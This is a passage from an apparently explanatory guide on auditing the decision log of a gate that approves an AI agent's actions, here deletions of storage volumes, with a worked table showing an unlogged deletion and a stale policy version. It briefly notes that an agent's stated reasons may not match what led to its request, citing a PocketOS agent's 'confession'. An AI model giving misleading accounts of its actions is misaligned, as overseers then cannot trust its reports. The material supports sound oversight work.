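| 1 | 09:10 | `vol-410`, staging, 40 GB | Allow, version 14 | Deleted by the agent |
| 2 | 10:25 | `vol-202`, production, 300 GB | Deny, version 14 | None |
| 3 | 11:40 | `vol-415` | None | Deleted with an old script's key |
| 4 | 12:30 | `vol-421`, staging, 800 GB | Allow, version 14 | Deleted by the agent |
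| 5 | 13:05 | `vol-430`, staging, 900 GB | Escalate, version 15; approved by Lee at 13:08 | Deleted by the agent at 13:09 |
| 6 | 14:15 | `vol-433`, staging, 60 GB | Allow, version 15 | None |

The chain passes verification, and the four decision records written before 13:30 match the checkpoint. Nothing outside the company yet confirms the decision in row 6.

Matching effects to decisions shows that row 3 is a deletion with no logged decision. Either the gate never recorded one, or someone removed the record and rebuilt the chain before the 13:30 checkpoint. The provider's record suggests the first explanation, because the deletion was made with an old script's key, which would let a program reach the provider without going through the gate. The company should cancel the key and look for other deletions made with it.

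Matching in the other direction turns up row 6, where the gate allowed a deletion that the provider didn't record. The call may have failed, or the provider's record may be late. The auditor can check whether `vol-433` still exists. If it doesn't, the provider's log is incomplete, and the auditor can rely less on the "None" in row 2, even though a denied action should have no effect record.

The gate applied version 14 of the policy to row 4 when version 15 had already been in force for half an hour, perhaps because it was still using a stored copy. Version 15 would have sent the request to a person. Re-evaluating the row under version 14 doesn't reveal the error, because that version allows the deletion of an 800 GB staging volume. The auditor should rerun every decision between noon and 13:05, when the first record under version 15 appears. The company should find out whether anyone needed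 the data on `vol-421`.

That leaves the approval in row 5 to check. Lee answered before the deletion, so the order is right. The auditor still has to find out what the approval screen showed and confirm that Lee didn't start the request.

An audit that checked only the hashes would have missed both the unrecorded decision and the outdated policy. If a company routinely tests its gate with requests the gate must refuse, the auditor can also look for gaps by checking that those refusals appear in the log on schedule.

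### When there is no effect record

The second step assumes that something other than the gate recorded the effect. Older industrial devices may keep no log, or one that holds only recent events and has no reliable clock. The auditor then has to infer the effect from the plant's measurements. If a gate allowed an agent to open a valve at 14:00, the flow measured downstream should rise soon afterwards.

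This evidence is weaker than a provider's record. A rise in flow doesn't show who opened the valve, and the sensors can miss small or brief changes. A device in front of the controller that copies every incoming command would help, but the copies would show only that a command arrived, not that the valve moved.

### Limits of a perfect log

Even a complete, unaltered log with a decision for every effect can't show that the policy was right. Row 1 would pass every test even if the company had needed the data on `vol-410`, because version 14 of the policy allowed the deletion. Someone who understands the work has to judge whether the rules are right.

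The log also cannot show whether the attributes were true. The record for the mislabelled `vol-303` will contain "staging", and re-evaluation will confirm the decision to allow its deletion. The auditor can find the error only by examining the volume or asking the people who use it.

The log also can't show why the model proposed the action. It can hold the text the model received and produced, including any stated reasons, but those reasons may not be what led to the request, as with the PocketOS agent's "confession". Rerunning the agent doesn't show why either. NovaFabric can repeat a run using the recorded model replies, which tests whether the surrounding software would send the same requests again. The model itself doesn't run, so the test doesn't show how it arrived at those replies.
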